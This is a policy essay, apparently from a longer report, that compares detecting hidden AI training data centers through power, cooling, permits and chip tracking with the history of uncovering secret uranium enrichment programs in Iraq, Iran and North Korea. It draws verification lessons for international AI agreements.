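Nvidia rates each chip at 700 watts. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives a general factor of 1.74 for other equipment, such as processors, memory and network switches, and 1.2 for cooling and other overhead at sites owned by large cloud companies. These raise the total to about 1.46 kilowatts per chip, or 42 MW for the cluster. The run would use about 100 gigawatt-hours over 100 days. A diffusion plant would use about 13.5 gigawatt-hours to produce one significant quantity, and a modern centrifuge plant would use about 0.27 gigawatt-hours.

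Epoch AI believes that most leading developers now train with 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast as 16-bit numbers. With 8-bit training and the same 40 percent utilization, the run would need about 14,500 chips and 21 MW.

A fiftyfold cut in energy per operation, like the one between diffusion and modern centrifuges, would reduce the original 42 MW to 0.84 MW. An algorithm that reached the same capability with a fiftieth of the operations would have the same effect, but enrichment has no equivalent to this second kind of improvement.

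### How developers have spent the gains

Developers have not used better chips to build smaller data centers. Epoch AI measures a site's capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would match its performance. The largest site had about 80,000 in August 2024 and 300,000 by June 2025. By November 2026 the largest site was Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's data center in Memphis, Tennessee, which Epoch AI estimated at 1.1 million. A single run using all of that capacity at the rate in the example would complete 10^26 FLOP in less than three days.

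Amazon's New Carlisle data center in Indiana, which Anthropic uses, was the largest site by power in November 2026. Epoch AI put the site's computing equipment at 1,037 MW and that of Colossus 2 at 946 MW. Epoch AI (2025) expected Microsoft's Fairwater data center to use more power than Los Angeles, a comparison like the one between Oak Ridge and Detroit.

According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for computing capacity at one site doubles every seven months (about 3.3-fold growth a year), while the record for power doubles every ten (about 2.3-fold). This implies that computing per watt improves about 1.4-fold a year. If developers had kept their largest sites at the same capacity, each year's site would have needed about 30 percent less power than the last, but they expanded so fast that power more than doubled each year.

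Economists call this pattern the Jevons paradox, after a 19th-century economist who observed that more efficient steam engines increased Britain's use of coal. Developers behave this way mainly because a larger training run usually produces a better model than competitors have, and because popular services need many chips to answer their users. Neither reason has much of an equivalent in enrichment, since cheaper fuel does not allow a reactor to use twice as much of it.

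The site needed for a *given* capability still shrinks. By most estimates, algorithmic efficiency improves about threefold a year. Combined with 1.4-fold better hardware, that would cut the power needed for the same result by a factor of about 4.3 a year. The following table extends both trends from the 42 MW example.

| Years from now | Largest site, if its power doubles every 10 months | Site that could match today's 10^26 FLOP run in 100 days |
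|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 GW | 42 MW |
| 1 | 2.4 GW | 9.8 MW |
| 2 | 5.5 GW | 2.3 MW |
| 3 | 12.6 GW | 0.5 MW |

The middle column is probably too high by the third year, because a single site that needed more power than New York City's peak demand, which Epoch AI gives as 11 GW, would be very hard to supply. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* projects that all AI data centers in the United States together will need 20 to 30 GW by late 2027. The right-hand column assumes that the owner can buy the newest chips and knows the best methods, so it fits a leading company better than a small country. Even if both trends slowed by half, the columns would still move in opposite directions.

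This is why both sides of the argument can cite the same industry. Each year it gets easier for an overseer to find out who is about to train the world's most capable model, because the candidates are few and enormous, but harder to find out who can reproduce a dangerous ability from three years ago.

### What satellite images and permits reveal

Three features help Epoch AI tell a modern AI data center from a warehouse or factory. Almost all of the electricity becomes heat, so the site needs rows of large cooling units, usually on the roof or around the building. It also has backup generators, often in a line beside the building, and a substation that connects it to the power grid. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* identifies cooling as the feature that makes large sites discoverable.

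Analysts can estimate a data center's power from its cooling equipment. At a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, they counted seven cooling towers on one building, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. Their model, fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, gave a capacity of 210.5 MW. The cooling water flow listed in a permit document for the site corresponds to almost exactly the same capacity.

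Epoch AI's analysis suggests that its estimates of computing power supply are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. In one early attempt, analysts mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Wisconsin site for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Some standard Amazon buildings hold tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious fans outside. Epoch AI expects that design to become less practical as chips use more power in the same space.

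Estimates can also change substantially after publication. In July 2026 Epoch AI put Colossus 2 at 1,246 MW and about 1.48 million H100-equivalents, but it later reduced these figures to 946 MW and 1.11 million. The reduction of 363,000 H100-equivalents is more than twelve times the 29,000 chips in the example above, so a correction to the estimate for one known site can be larger than a cluster that an inspector would want to find.

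Power draw is a poor guide to computing capacity unless the analyst also knows which chips are inside. New Carlisle draws about 10 percent more power than Colossus 2 but has about 26 percent less capacity, because Amazon uses its own chips there. Images also cannot show who is renting the chips or for what purpose.

Public records fill some of these gaps. American data centers normally need an air quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application may list every generator, the planned buildings and the owner. Epoch AI had six sources, including company statements, on power at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas. Their figures ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

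Much of this evidence exists because the owners have no reason to hide the facilities. Companies announce new data centers to investors, and local governments publish the permits. Epoch AI usually learns of a site from these announcements or from the news, and only then looks for it in satellite images. For example, after the New York Times reported that Amazon had data centers in Mississippi, analysts searched one county and found a large area of cleared land. They recognized the buildings there by their resemblance to Amazon's in Indiana.

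Habib describes the same limitation for enrichment. Satellite images of Pakistan's Kahuta plant show its production areas clearly enough to estimate their scale, but an analyst looking for a secret centrifuge plant first needs other information about its rough location. A careful search of a region is much more likely to find a 1 GW data center, though, than a 500-square-meter building.

The method does work outside the United States. Epoch AI used it to study a Huawei data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, and estimated its capacity at 7 percent of Colossus 2's. That is roughly 78,000 H100-equivalents, more than twice as many as the example requires.

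Other analysts do similar work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* mentions the research firm SemiAnalysis, which sells its estimates to companies. The paper also notes that Epoch AI has published its methods but does not explain in detail how to read the images, which makes the work harder for outsiders to repeat.

### How large an unlisted site could be

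Epoch AI's database covered 96 sites in late November 2026, with 15.1 GW of computing equipment. Earlier that month, Epoch estimated that the database included 45 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent interval of 30 to 78 percent. If the sites outside the database get as much computing from each watt, their equipment totals about 18 GW, with a range of 4 to 35 GW. The computing equipment in the 42 MW example would draw about 35 MW, or 0.2 percent of that 18 GW.

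These sites may be unlisted because Epoch AI concentrates on the largest data centers and on the United States, rather than because anyone has hidden them. Epoch AI warns that many sites below 100 MW may be missing. Even a site just under that size could be important, because 100 MW of the computing equipment in the example would include about 82,000 chips and complete 10^26 FLOP in five weeks.

A public database is also a poor guide to what a government could find. Intelligence agencies have better images and can combine them with other sources, such as informants and purchase records, but they would be looking for an owner who published no permits and made no announcements. Epoch AI's coverage therefore shows only that searches based on openly available evidence become unreliable somewhere around 100 MW, not how large a secret data center could be. That level is well above the power needed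 for a training run that California regulates.

The 42 MW example is still far more visible than a small enrichment plant, because it draws about 200 times as much power as Habib's 1,000 centrifuges and needs proportionally more cooling. But 42 MW is not unusual for an industrial site or an ordinary large data center, so a search for sites of that size would turn up many candidates to check.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) is more optimistic about what governments could achieve. Even under deliberately pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics, it finds that states could probably verify many AI agreements without speculative advances. Some could be verified with existing hardware, while others would need major investment in new equipment. The finding covers chip records and inspections as well as satellite images. Tracking chips from the factory would help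 most with small sites, because 29,000 chips could be traced even if nobody recognized the building that housed them.

### Training across several sites

The compute used in the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI, while the capacity of the largest site grows about 3.3-fold. Developers can make up part of the difference by training for longer or using more of a site's chips. They can also connect several sites and train one model across them.

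In an ordinary training run, the chips combine their updates to the model's weights after every step, which takes longer when the chips are at distant sites. Some methods let each group of chips work longer between exchanges, though the resulting model can be somewhat worse than one from an ordinary run with the same compute.

Large companies already do this between their own data centers. Google trained Gemini Ultra, its most capable model of 2023, at several sites, using an estimated 5 × 10^25 FLOP in total. OpenAI said in 2025 that it had trained GPT-4.5 across multiple data centers. That November, Microsoft announced that a high-speed network would link its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta so they could work on the same job. These projects do little to make training harder to see, because each site is among the largest in the world.

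Runs over the ordinary internet are much smaller. In 2024 Prime Intellect used computers on three continents to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on 1 trillion fragments of text. By the usual rule of thumb, that took 6 × 10^22 FLOP. In March 2026 Covenant-72B's developers announced that volunteers had trained its 72 billion weights on about 1.1 trillion fragments, in what they described as the largest run of its kind. It took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly a two-hundredth of 10^26.

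The second run was eight times larger than the first and came about 16 months later. At fivefold growth a year, the leading companies' runs would have grown by a factor of 8.5 over the same period, so the internet runs did not catch up. But two runs are too few to establish a trend, and both were limited by what volunteers or a small company could afford. A government could pay for more chips and faster connections.

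A training run split across many small sites would still need at least as many chips and as much electricity in total, but it would not need the single large building that satellite analysts look for. If developers could train leading models this way with little loss, being able to see the largest data centers would no longer reassure anyone that no other large runs were under way. The case for counting chips would then be stronger.

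### Chips other than graphics processors

Most of the chips in the largest data centers are graphics processors or similar designs, and their efficiency has improved steadily. At the 1.4-fold yearly rate implied by Epoch AI's records, a fiftyfold reduction in energy per operation would take about 11 years. A new kind of chip could bring that reduction more suddenly, as the centrifuge did for enrichment.

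Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs. In 2025 it said that its latest generation, Ironwood, was nearly 30 times as power-efficient as its first cloud TPU, from 2018. That is an average improvement of about 1.6 times a year over seven years, which is a little faster than the general trend but still gradual. Google was describing its own product, and such comparisons often favor the number formats that the newer chip handles best.

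IBM has reported a larger gain in energy efficiency with NorthPole, an experimental chip that keeps a model's weights next to the circuits that use them. Ordinary chips use a large share of their energy moving data between the processor and separate memory. In IBM's 2024 test with a language model of 3 billion weights, NorthPole produced about 73 times as many tokens per second per watt as the graphics processor with the fastest response. NorthPole was made with an older manufacturing process than the processors it was compared with.

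NorthPole's 73-fold gain is larger than the one centrifuges achieved over diffusion, but it applies only to running trained models, because the chip cannot train new ones. The model tested was also tiny by current standards. The test required fast responses, which make graphics processors less efficient because they have less time to group requests from many users and save energy by processing them together. No comparable measurement shows a fiftyfold gain for training a large model.

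The result matters more for running models than for training them. Running 400,000 copies of a model with 100 billion weights on 10,000 H100 chips, as in the earlier example, would take about 15 MW. If a chip like NorthPole could run large models with a fiftieth of the energy, the same number of copies would need 0.3 MW. A government could then run a great many copies for research or cyberattacks without a conspicuous site.

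### When AI would resemble the centrifuge case

Habib's centrifuge plant draws 200 kilowatts. At the 4.3-fold yearly rate used above, the power needed to match today's 10^26 FLOP run would fall from 42 MW to 200 kilowatts in a little under four years. If only hardware kept improving, it would take about 15 years. Better algorithms are therefore the main reason that data centers for a known capability might become as hard to see as centrifuge plants.

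The timing is uncertain because the pace of algorithmic progress is uncertain. The range of estimates for that pace in the study of 231 language models, combined with the same hardware trend, gives about two and a half to almost six years. All of these figures are extrapolated from recent averages, and the gains may be smaller for developers who cannot train at a large scale.

If the main concern is the most capable model in the world, the comparison with centrifuges will be misleading as long as leading developers keep using their efficiency gains to do larger training runs. A country that trained in a 0.5 MW building while its rivals used gigawatts would be years behind. For a fixed ability, such as helping an amateur produce a pathogen, the power needed to match a known result matters more, and it is already falling, as it did when uranium enrichment moved from diffusion to centrifuges.

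The leading sites could follow the same path if larger runs stopped producing better models, as Ilya Sutskever fears. Developers would then have less reason to use each improvement for a bigger run, and the power needed to train the best model could begin to fall. The largest data centers might remain because of the demand for inference, but their size would no longer indicate where the most capable models were being trained. Epoch AI's records for the largest sites would keep rising either way, but analysts could notice the change if developers reported the power used for each leading training run separately from the power of the site.

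## Which lessons of the centrifuge era carry over

Routine IAEA inspections did not uncover the secret enrichment programs in Iraq, Iran or North Korea. The first solid evidence came from defectors, exiles and intelligence agencies, and in North Korea the government showed a plant to visiting scientists. Inspectors gained wider powers after Iraq's program was discovered, but R. Scott Kemp has argued that no set of technology controls can now stop a determined state from acquiring centrifuges. Some lessons from those years concern secrecy in general and apply to AI, while the others depend on properties of uranium that AI does not share.

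### How the hidden plants came to light

Iraq began exploring electromagnetic enrichment in 1982 at Tuwaitha, its nuclear research center near Baghdad. This method uses machines called calutrons, in which a magnet bends a beam of charged uranium atoms and the lighter isotope follows a tighter curve than the heavier one. The United States had used calutrons during the Second World War and then abandoned them. IAEA inspectors visited Tuwaitha twice a year, but they checked only the facilities Iraq had declared. Those facilities made up not much more than a quarter of the site, according to Thorne (1992) in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*.

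In January 1990 Iraq began installing production calutrons at Tarmiya, 45 kilometers north of Baghdad. *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, an account by two of the inspectors, Davis and Kay, reports that the main hall had room for 70 calutrons. At full performance the plant could have produced 15 to 30 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year, enough for one or two bombs. Eight machines were running when American aircraft bombed the site during the 1991 Gulf War.

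The Americans did not know what they had hit at Tarmiya, which they thought might be a centrifuge plant or a missile factory. They recognized its importance only when reconnaissance showed hundreds of people removing equipment from a damaged building. Inspectors who arrived in May found the halls stripped, but they noticed a huge electricity supply, which did not fit Iraq's claim that it made transformers there. Around the same time, an Iraqi engineer fled the country and described the calutron program. American analysts had discounted the possibility of such a program because they considered the method slow and inefficient, according to the Wisconsin Project's *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program*.

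New reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqi crews digging up large metal discs near Tuwaitha. On June 28, inspectors arrived unannounced at a military camp west of Baghdad. While guards kept them at the gate, some of them climbed a water tower and saw about 100 trucks leaving through the back. Others drove around the camp and photographed the cargo, which included calutron magnets, while Iraqi security men shot at them. Iraq declared its enrichment program on July 7, nine years after the work began. Kay later told the US Senate that the inspectors could not have operated without allied intelligence (Los Angeles Times, *U.N. Sleuth Credits Allied Data on Iraq*).

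Iran's centrifuge program had been secret for more than 15 years when an exiled opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, revealed the Natanz site in August 2002, about two years after construction began. Iran confirmed in February 2003 that it was building two centrifuge plants. As Wood and colleagues recount, inspectors then found evidence of enrichment experiments that Iran should have reported, and traces of highly enriched uranium that suggested some of the equipment came from abroad. Natanz itself did not yet break the rules, because the arrangements that then applied to Iran required a government to report a new plant only 180 days before nuclear material arrived.

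Western intelligence agencies found the next Iranian plant, at Fordow, inside a mountain near Qom. Iran told the IAEA about it on September 21, 2009, apparently because it had learned that the plant had been discovered. Four days later the leaders of the United States, Britain and France announced the discovery. Iran said construction began in 2007, but satellite images obtained by the IAEA showed building work between 2002 and 2004 and again from 2006. Other governments therefore exposed the plant two to seven years after work began, and before it had enriched any uranium.

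Fordow was designed for about 3,000 centrifuges, too few to fuel a power reactor but enough for a weapons program. Boyer calculates that a secret plant with 2,900 Iranian machines could turn less than one standard cylinder of reactor-grade uranium into a significant quantity of weapons-grade material in 140 days.

North Korea revealed its centrifuge plant itself. In 2008, Wood and colleagues could cite reported traces of highly enriched uranium on North Korean documents, but no evidence of a plant. In November 2010, North Korean officials showed Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, a hall at Yongbyon that they said held 2,000 centrifuges. They told him that construction had started in April 2009, the month North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors. Hecker doubted that they could have built it so fast without practicing elsewhere first.

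Analysts have since identified a probable second plant at Kangson, near Pyongyang. Panda described it publicly in 2018, about 15 years after construction of the main building. Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, says that heat from the building helped reveal it. Wood and colleagues consider centrifuge plants impossible to detect by infrared imaging. Both may be right, because heat readings that cannot find a plant among thousands of buildings may still help confirm a suspicion about a particular one. In September 2024, North Korean state media published photographs of Kim Jong Un among rows of centrifuges, without giving the location.

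### Kemp's case against relying on technology controls

Kemp (2014) argues in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* that nearly all states could now build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help or any materials that export controls could deny them. He draws on the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries, and formerly secret American and British government studies support his conclusion.

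Kemp argues that the requirements stayed the same while industry advanced. A country that wants a first bomb does not need a modern commercial centrifuge, and the machine tools used to make the early ones were advanced in the 1950s but are ordinary today. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, he says the technical barrier disappeared gradually in the 1970s and 1980s. Jenkins, in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, reports that 13 of the 20 states built enrichment facilities without outside help. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), citing the same study, reports that 14 countries acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources.

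Kemp, quoted by Milan, estimated that a plant able to supply one bomb a year could cost as little as $20 million. Davis and Kay estimate that Iraq spent $5 to 10 billion and employed about 27,000 people. Iraq was also designing a weapon and pursuing several enrichment methods, so the two costs aren't directly comparable. But the gap suggests that a government could hide a program much more easily if it stuck to one simple type of machine.

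Such a plant is also hard to find. Most of its pipes operate below atmospheric pressure, so air leaks in and very little uranium gas leaks out. Wood and colleagues, including Kemp, conclude that nobody could detect those emissions from more than a few kilometers away.

If a state can build centrifuges alone and in secret, governments that want to keep it from building a bomb have to address its reasons for wanting one. Kemp recommends strengthening the norm against nuclear weapons and reducing the threats that make states seek them. He notes that Italy and Sweden developed centrifuge technology but never built weapons. Most countries in his study did the same, apparently satisfied to know that they could build weapons if they had to.

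Kemp would keep export controls because they still obstruct high-performance centrifuges and other routes to a bomb, and they force a state to spend time solving problems that a supplier could have solved for it. He also accepts that managing a research program remains difficult. Political and bureaucratic failings seem to have held back Libya and possibly Iraq, and controls on technology can make such failings worse.

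The countries in this history all chose to develop centrifuges, and some, like Italy and Sweden, were rich and industrialized. Their success is weaker evidence of what a poor country with few engineers could do, though Kemp believes that many or most developing countries could now find the necessary people and tools.

### The objections

Montgomery reaches almost the opposite conclusion, that the spread of the centrifuge slowed proliferation because the countries that bought the technology made poor purchases. The drawings that Abdul Qadeer Khan stole from Urenco were incomplete and described a model Urenco had abandoned. That model had a long rotor made of several connected sections, which is much harder to build than a short, single-section one. Pakistan dropped its own plans for a simpler machine to pursue the stolen design. Kemp estimates that Pakistan took six years to develop its centrifuge,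 while countries that designed their own simple machines took two years on average.

Using the same suppliers and parts also exposed Khan's customers, because investigators who uncovered the network learned about several countries' programs at once. American and British intelligence knew by 2000 that Khan was supplying Libya. In 2003 they tracked components from the factory to a ship, the BBC China, which the authorities intercepted on its way to Libya.

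Montgomery uses the figures of six years and two years to explain the past, but they also support Kemp's warning about the future. If importing designs was the slow and conspicuous route, a competent government would build a simple centrifuge at home and place few traceable foreign orders. Montgomery argues that the states most eager for a bomb often lack confidence in their own industry and look for shortcuts. Export controls and intelligence should therefore work better against weak states in a hurry than against a patient state with capable engineers.

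Eliza Gheorghe, in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (2019), gives suppliers a larger role than Kemp does. When many countries compete to sell nuclear technology, buyers can use competing offers to get equipment on looser terms. Great powers can stop this by restricting what suppliers sell, and they do it best when they are not intense rivals. She counts seven countries that acquired nuclear weapons between 1945 and 1974, two between 1975 and 1990, and one between 1991 and 2014.

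The number of new nuclear powers thus fell in the same decades in which, according to Kemp, the technical barrier disappeared. This is evidence against the view that difficulty alone kept the number low. It fits both Gheorghe's account of supplier restraint and Kemp's view that most states did not want the bomb enough. Gheorghe's study cannot be used to choose between these explanations because it deliberately leaves aside why states seek nuclear weapons. It also covers reactors and plutonium, for which a buyer may depend on suppliers more than for a simple centrifuge.

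Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, broadly agrees with Kemp and credits the NPT with much of the restraint. In 2014, he counted nine states known or suspected to have carried out secret nuclear activities after joining the treaty. All but Iraq and Syria had given up these activities by choice or under persuasion, well short of a weapon.

### What inspectors gained after Iraq

Before 1991 the IAEA already had the right to ask for a "special inspection" at an undeclared location. Davis and Kay write that the agency had never done so, and that no treaty member had ever asked for a special inspection in Iraq or supplied information to justify one. The agency's directors also had a policy of not working with intelligence services.

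Both habits changed after the discoveries in Iraq. The IAEA began using satellite images and information from governments, and its inspectors began taking environmental samples. In 1992 its board asked states to report a new plant as soon as they decided to build it, which would close the 180-day gap that later applied to Natanz. In 1993 the agency demanded a special inspection in North Korea. North Korea refused and announced it would leave the NPT, but suspended its withdrawal a few months later.

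The Additional Protocol of 1997 went further by widening what a state has to declare. A state that adopts it must tell the IAEA about its uranium mines, its factories for centrifuge parts, its exports of specialized equipment and its ten-year plans for the nuclear fuel cycle. It must also report fuel-cycle research that involves no nuclear material, and describe every building on a nuclear site. At Tuwaitha, this would have entitled inspectors to a description of the other three quarters of the center.

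Inspectors can check a state's declarations with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already at the site. They may also ask to take samples at a place the state has not declared. If the state cannot let them in, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy them at a neighboring location or in some other way. The state can shield commercial secrets during a visit as long as the inspectors can still answer their question.

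Wider declarations give a dishonest government more to falsify, though they do not directly reveal a secret plant. Thorne reports that Iraq had almost 400 tonnes of natural uranium it had never mentioned to the IAEA, some of it a byproduct of fertilizer production. Under the protocol, Iraq would have had to conceal that production as well as the calutrons, and keep its account of both consistent with its trade records and any satellite images. Even so, inspectors would have needed a reason to ask about a supposed transformer factory at Tarmiya.

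The Additional Protocol's main weakness is that states can decline it. More than 140 have brought it into force. Iran signed it in 2003 but never ratified it, and applied it voluntarily until 2006 and again from 2016 to 2021. North Korea has never signed. As a result, inspectors have their widest access in countries that want to reassure their neighbors and can lose it in those under the most suspicion.

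### Lessons that apply to AI

Analysts misread Tarmiya because they expected centrifuges. A calutron plant is easy to spot if one looks for large power lines, but Western agencies had put their effort into other methods. Kemp (2008), in *Initial Analysis of the Detectability of UO2F2 Aerosols*, later proposed searching the air for particles from the plants that turn uranium into gas, since these plants might be easier to detect than the centrifuges they supply. He called for more research before anyone relied on the idea. His reasoning is sound regardless, because a centrifuge plant uses less electricity than a diffusion plant but needs just as much uranium.

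An overseer of AI could also combine several kinds of evidence, such as power supply, cooling equipment, chip purchases and cloud bills. Unlike the signs of enrichment, all four depend on how much compute the developer uses, so an algorithm that needs less compute would weaken them all at once. Three independent searches that each have a 30 percent chance of finding a hidden project have about a 66 percent chance together, but if all three fail whenever the project is small, the combined chance stays close to 30 percent. The overseer would therefore need some evidence that does not depend on compute, such as whom an organization hires, what data it buys or what its models can do.

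The case for acting early is strong in both fields. Khan's network supplied Iran with centrifuge drawings and parts in 1987, ten years before the IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol. Iraq did not need a smuggler for its calutrons. Davis and Kay found that export controls covered none of the machine tools, vacuum parts or electronics the program required. Iraq ordered the iron for its magnets from European foundries in a rough shape that would not arouse suspicion, then machined the pieces at home.

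Advanced chips are a better target for early controls than centrifuge parts were. A few dozen people can build a small centrifuge plant, if Kemp is right, but no country yet makes the most advanced chips without foreign equipment. It would also be easier to recover from starting chip controls late, because older chips come to matter less to leading developers, while a 1960s centrifuge can still enrich uranium for a bomb. Access is also easier to arrange in advance, because a company can fit meters and seals while a data center is under construction, before it has confidential customers.

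Kemp's argument implies that this advantage is temporary. He thinks centrifuge controls failed because industry became able to meet a requirement that stayed fixed. For any given AI capability, the requirement falls even as industry improves, so chip controls will become ineffective sooner against a rival satisfied with a dangerous older model than against one that wants the best model.

His alternative, influencing motives, is harder to apply to AI. Sweden could develop centrifuges and still decide not to build a bomb, but a developer that trains a very capable model may already have the dangerous ability, without any further decision to acquire it. Governments and companies also want such models for many ordinary purposes, so an ally's security guarantee would not persuade them to give the models up. Diplomacy may still influence narrower choices, such as whether to publish a model's weights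 or attempt a type of training that rivals find threatening.

Informants exposed much of what inspectors could not see in Iraq and Iran, and they would probably matter for AI too. Their usefulness depends partly on how many people know about a project. If each participant in a secret project had a one in 1,000 chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of exposure that year would be 63 percent for a project with 1,000 people and 4 percent for one with 40. Large AI companies employ thousands of people, and staff often move to competitors, but a small team training a copied model in a military building would be much less likely to leak.

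A program that employs many people can still stay secret if they are afraid to talk. Iraq's program had about 27,000 participants, yet no publicly known defector exposed the calutrons until after the 1991 Gulf War. An AI agreement would therefore need safe ways for employees to report violations, including to people outside their own country. It would also need inspectors to check their reports, since informants can lie. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an Iraqi defector code-named Curveball invented an account of mobile biological weapons laboratories, which American officials repeated in public.

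Physical evidence can mislead in the same way. North Korea ordered aluminum tubes in sizes that suited centrifuges, and Montgomery notes that samples it later gave to the US government carried traces of highly enriched uranium. Iraq also ordered aluminum tubes, but for rockets. American officials presented them as evidence of a revived centrifuge program before the 2003 invasion. In March 2003 the IAEA reported that it had found no sign of a revived nuclear program, but the US government would not accept the remaining doubt.

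An AI inspector would face such doubt more often, because the same chips can do both permitted and forbidden work. Panda and his co-author James McKeon warn that the more serious the possible consequences of a technology, the harder governments find it to disregard worst cases. They expect the main obstacles to verifying AI agreements to be political, as they were for nuclear weapons. Better instruments would reduce the amount of unexplained computing in a country, but its rivals would still have to decide how much to tolerate. If governments decided on a limit before an agreement began, and on what to do when a rival exceeded it, they would be less likely to treat every gap in the records as proof of cheating.

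### Lessons that mislead

The IAEA's significant quantity has stayed in place for half a century, but a threshold for AI cannot last that long because better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for the same result.

Governments have also treated closing a plant as ending a capability, and for enrichment this was partly justified. Libya could not enrich uranium after most of its equipment was shipped to the United States. But even in the nuclear case, a country that kept its scientists and its motive could start again. Iraqi officials told inspectors that they turned to secret enrichment because Israel had bombed their Osirak reactor in 1981. That explanation was convenient for them, and Iraq's earlier intentions remain unclear, but the calutron work began in 1982.

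Closing a data center accomplishes less, because the owner may keep a copy of the model's weights elsewhere. The closure would hinder new training and tasks that need thousands of chips, but not harmful uses of the model that need only a few.

Iraq's attempts to destroy evidence show how much physical material helped the inspectors. Iraqi crews demolished the physics building at Tuwaitha, burned records and spread rubble from elsewhere over the ruins. They buried calutron magnets in the desert and tried to blow some up, but the iron was too thick. In Iran, inspectors found traces of uranium that had been enriched in another country. A hidden training run leaves no comparable physical evidence, so inspectors would have to depend on records made during the run by tamper-evident equipment.

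Enrichment was also slow enough that a program could be discovered late and still leave time to respond. Iraq had worked for nine years and Iran for 15 when their programs came to light, and neither had a bomb. The inspection system changed even more slowly. Twenty-one years passed between the NPT's entry into force and the discoveries in Iraq, and another six before the IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, the compute needed for a given AI capability falls by a factor of 729 in six years. An AI inspectorate that needed a new treaty for each new power would write rules for methods developers had already abandoned. It could keep up only if governments could expand its powers quickly, as Baker recommends, without every member ratifying each change.

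| Lesson | Why it held for enrichment | Verdict for AI, and its condition |
|---|---|---|
| Do not rely on one signature | Iraq used a method that analysts had discounted, and centrifuge plants give off little heat | Holds if some of the evidence does not depend on the amount of compute |
| Secure access and upstream controls before the technology spreads | Iran had centrifuge designs ten years before the Additional Protocol existed | Holds while few companies can make advanced chips |
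| Expect human sources to matter | An engineer, an exile group and an infiltrated supply network exposed secret programs | Holds if a secret project needs many people and they can report it safely |
| Treat remaining doubt as a political choice | Aluminum tubes pointed to centrifuges in North Korea and rockets in Iraq | Holds if governments agree in advance how much unexplained computing to accept |
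| A threshold set once stays valid | The separative work needed for a bomb does not change | Misleads unless algorithms stop improving |
| Closing a plant removes the capability | A country without a plant cannot enrich more uranium | Misleads if a copy of the weights exists elsewhere, except for tasks that need thousands of chips |
| Forbidden work leaves a lasting physical trace | Uranium and heavy equipment are hard to destroy | Misleads unless tamper-evident records begin before the work does |
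| Overseers have decades to adapt | Secret programs ran for many years without producing a bomb | Misleads unless inspectors can update the rules without a new treaty |
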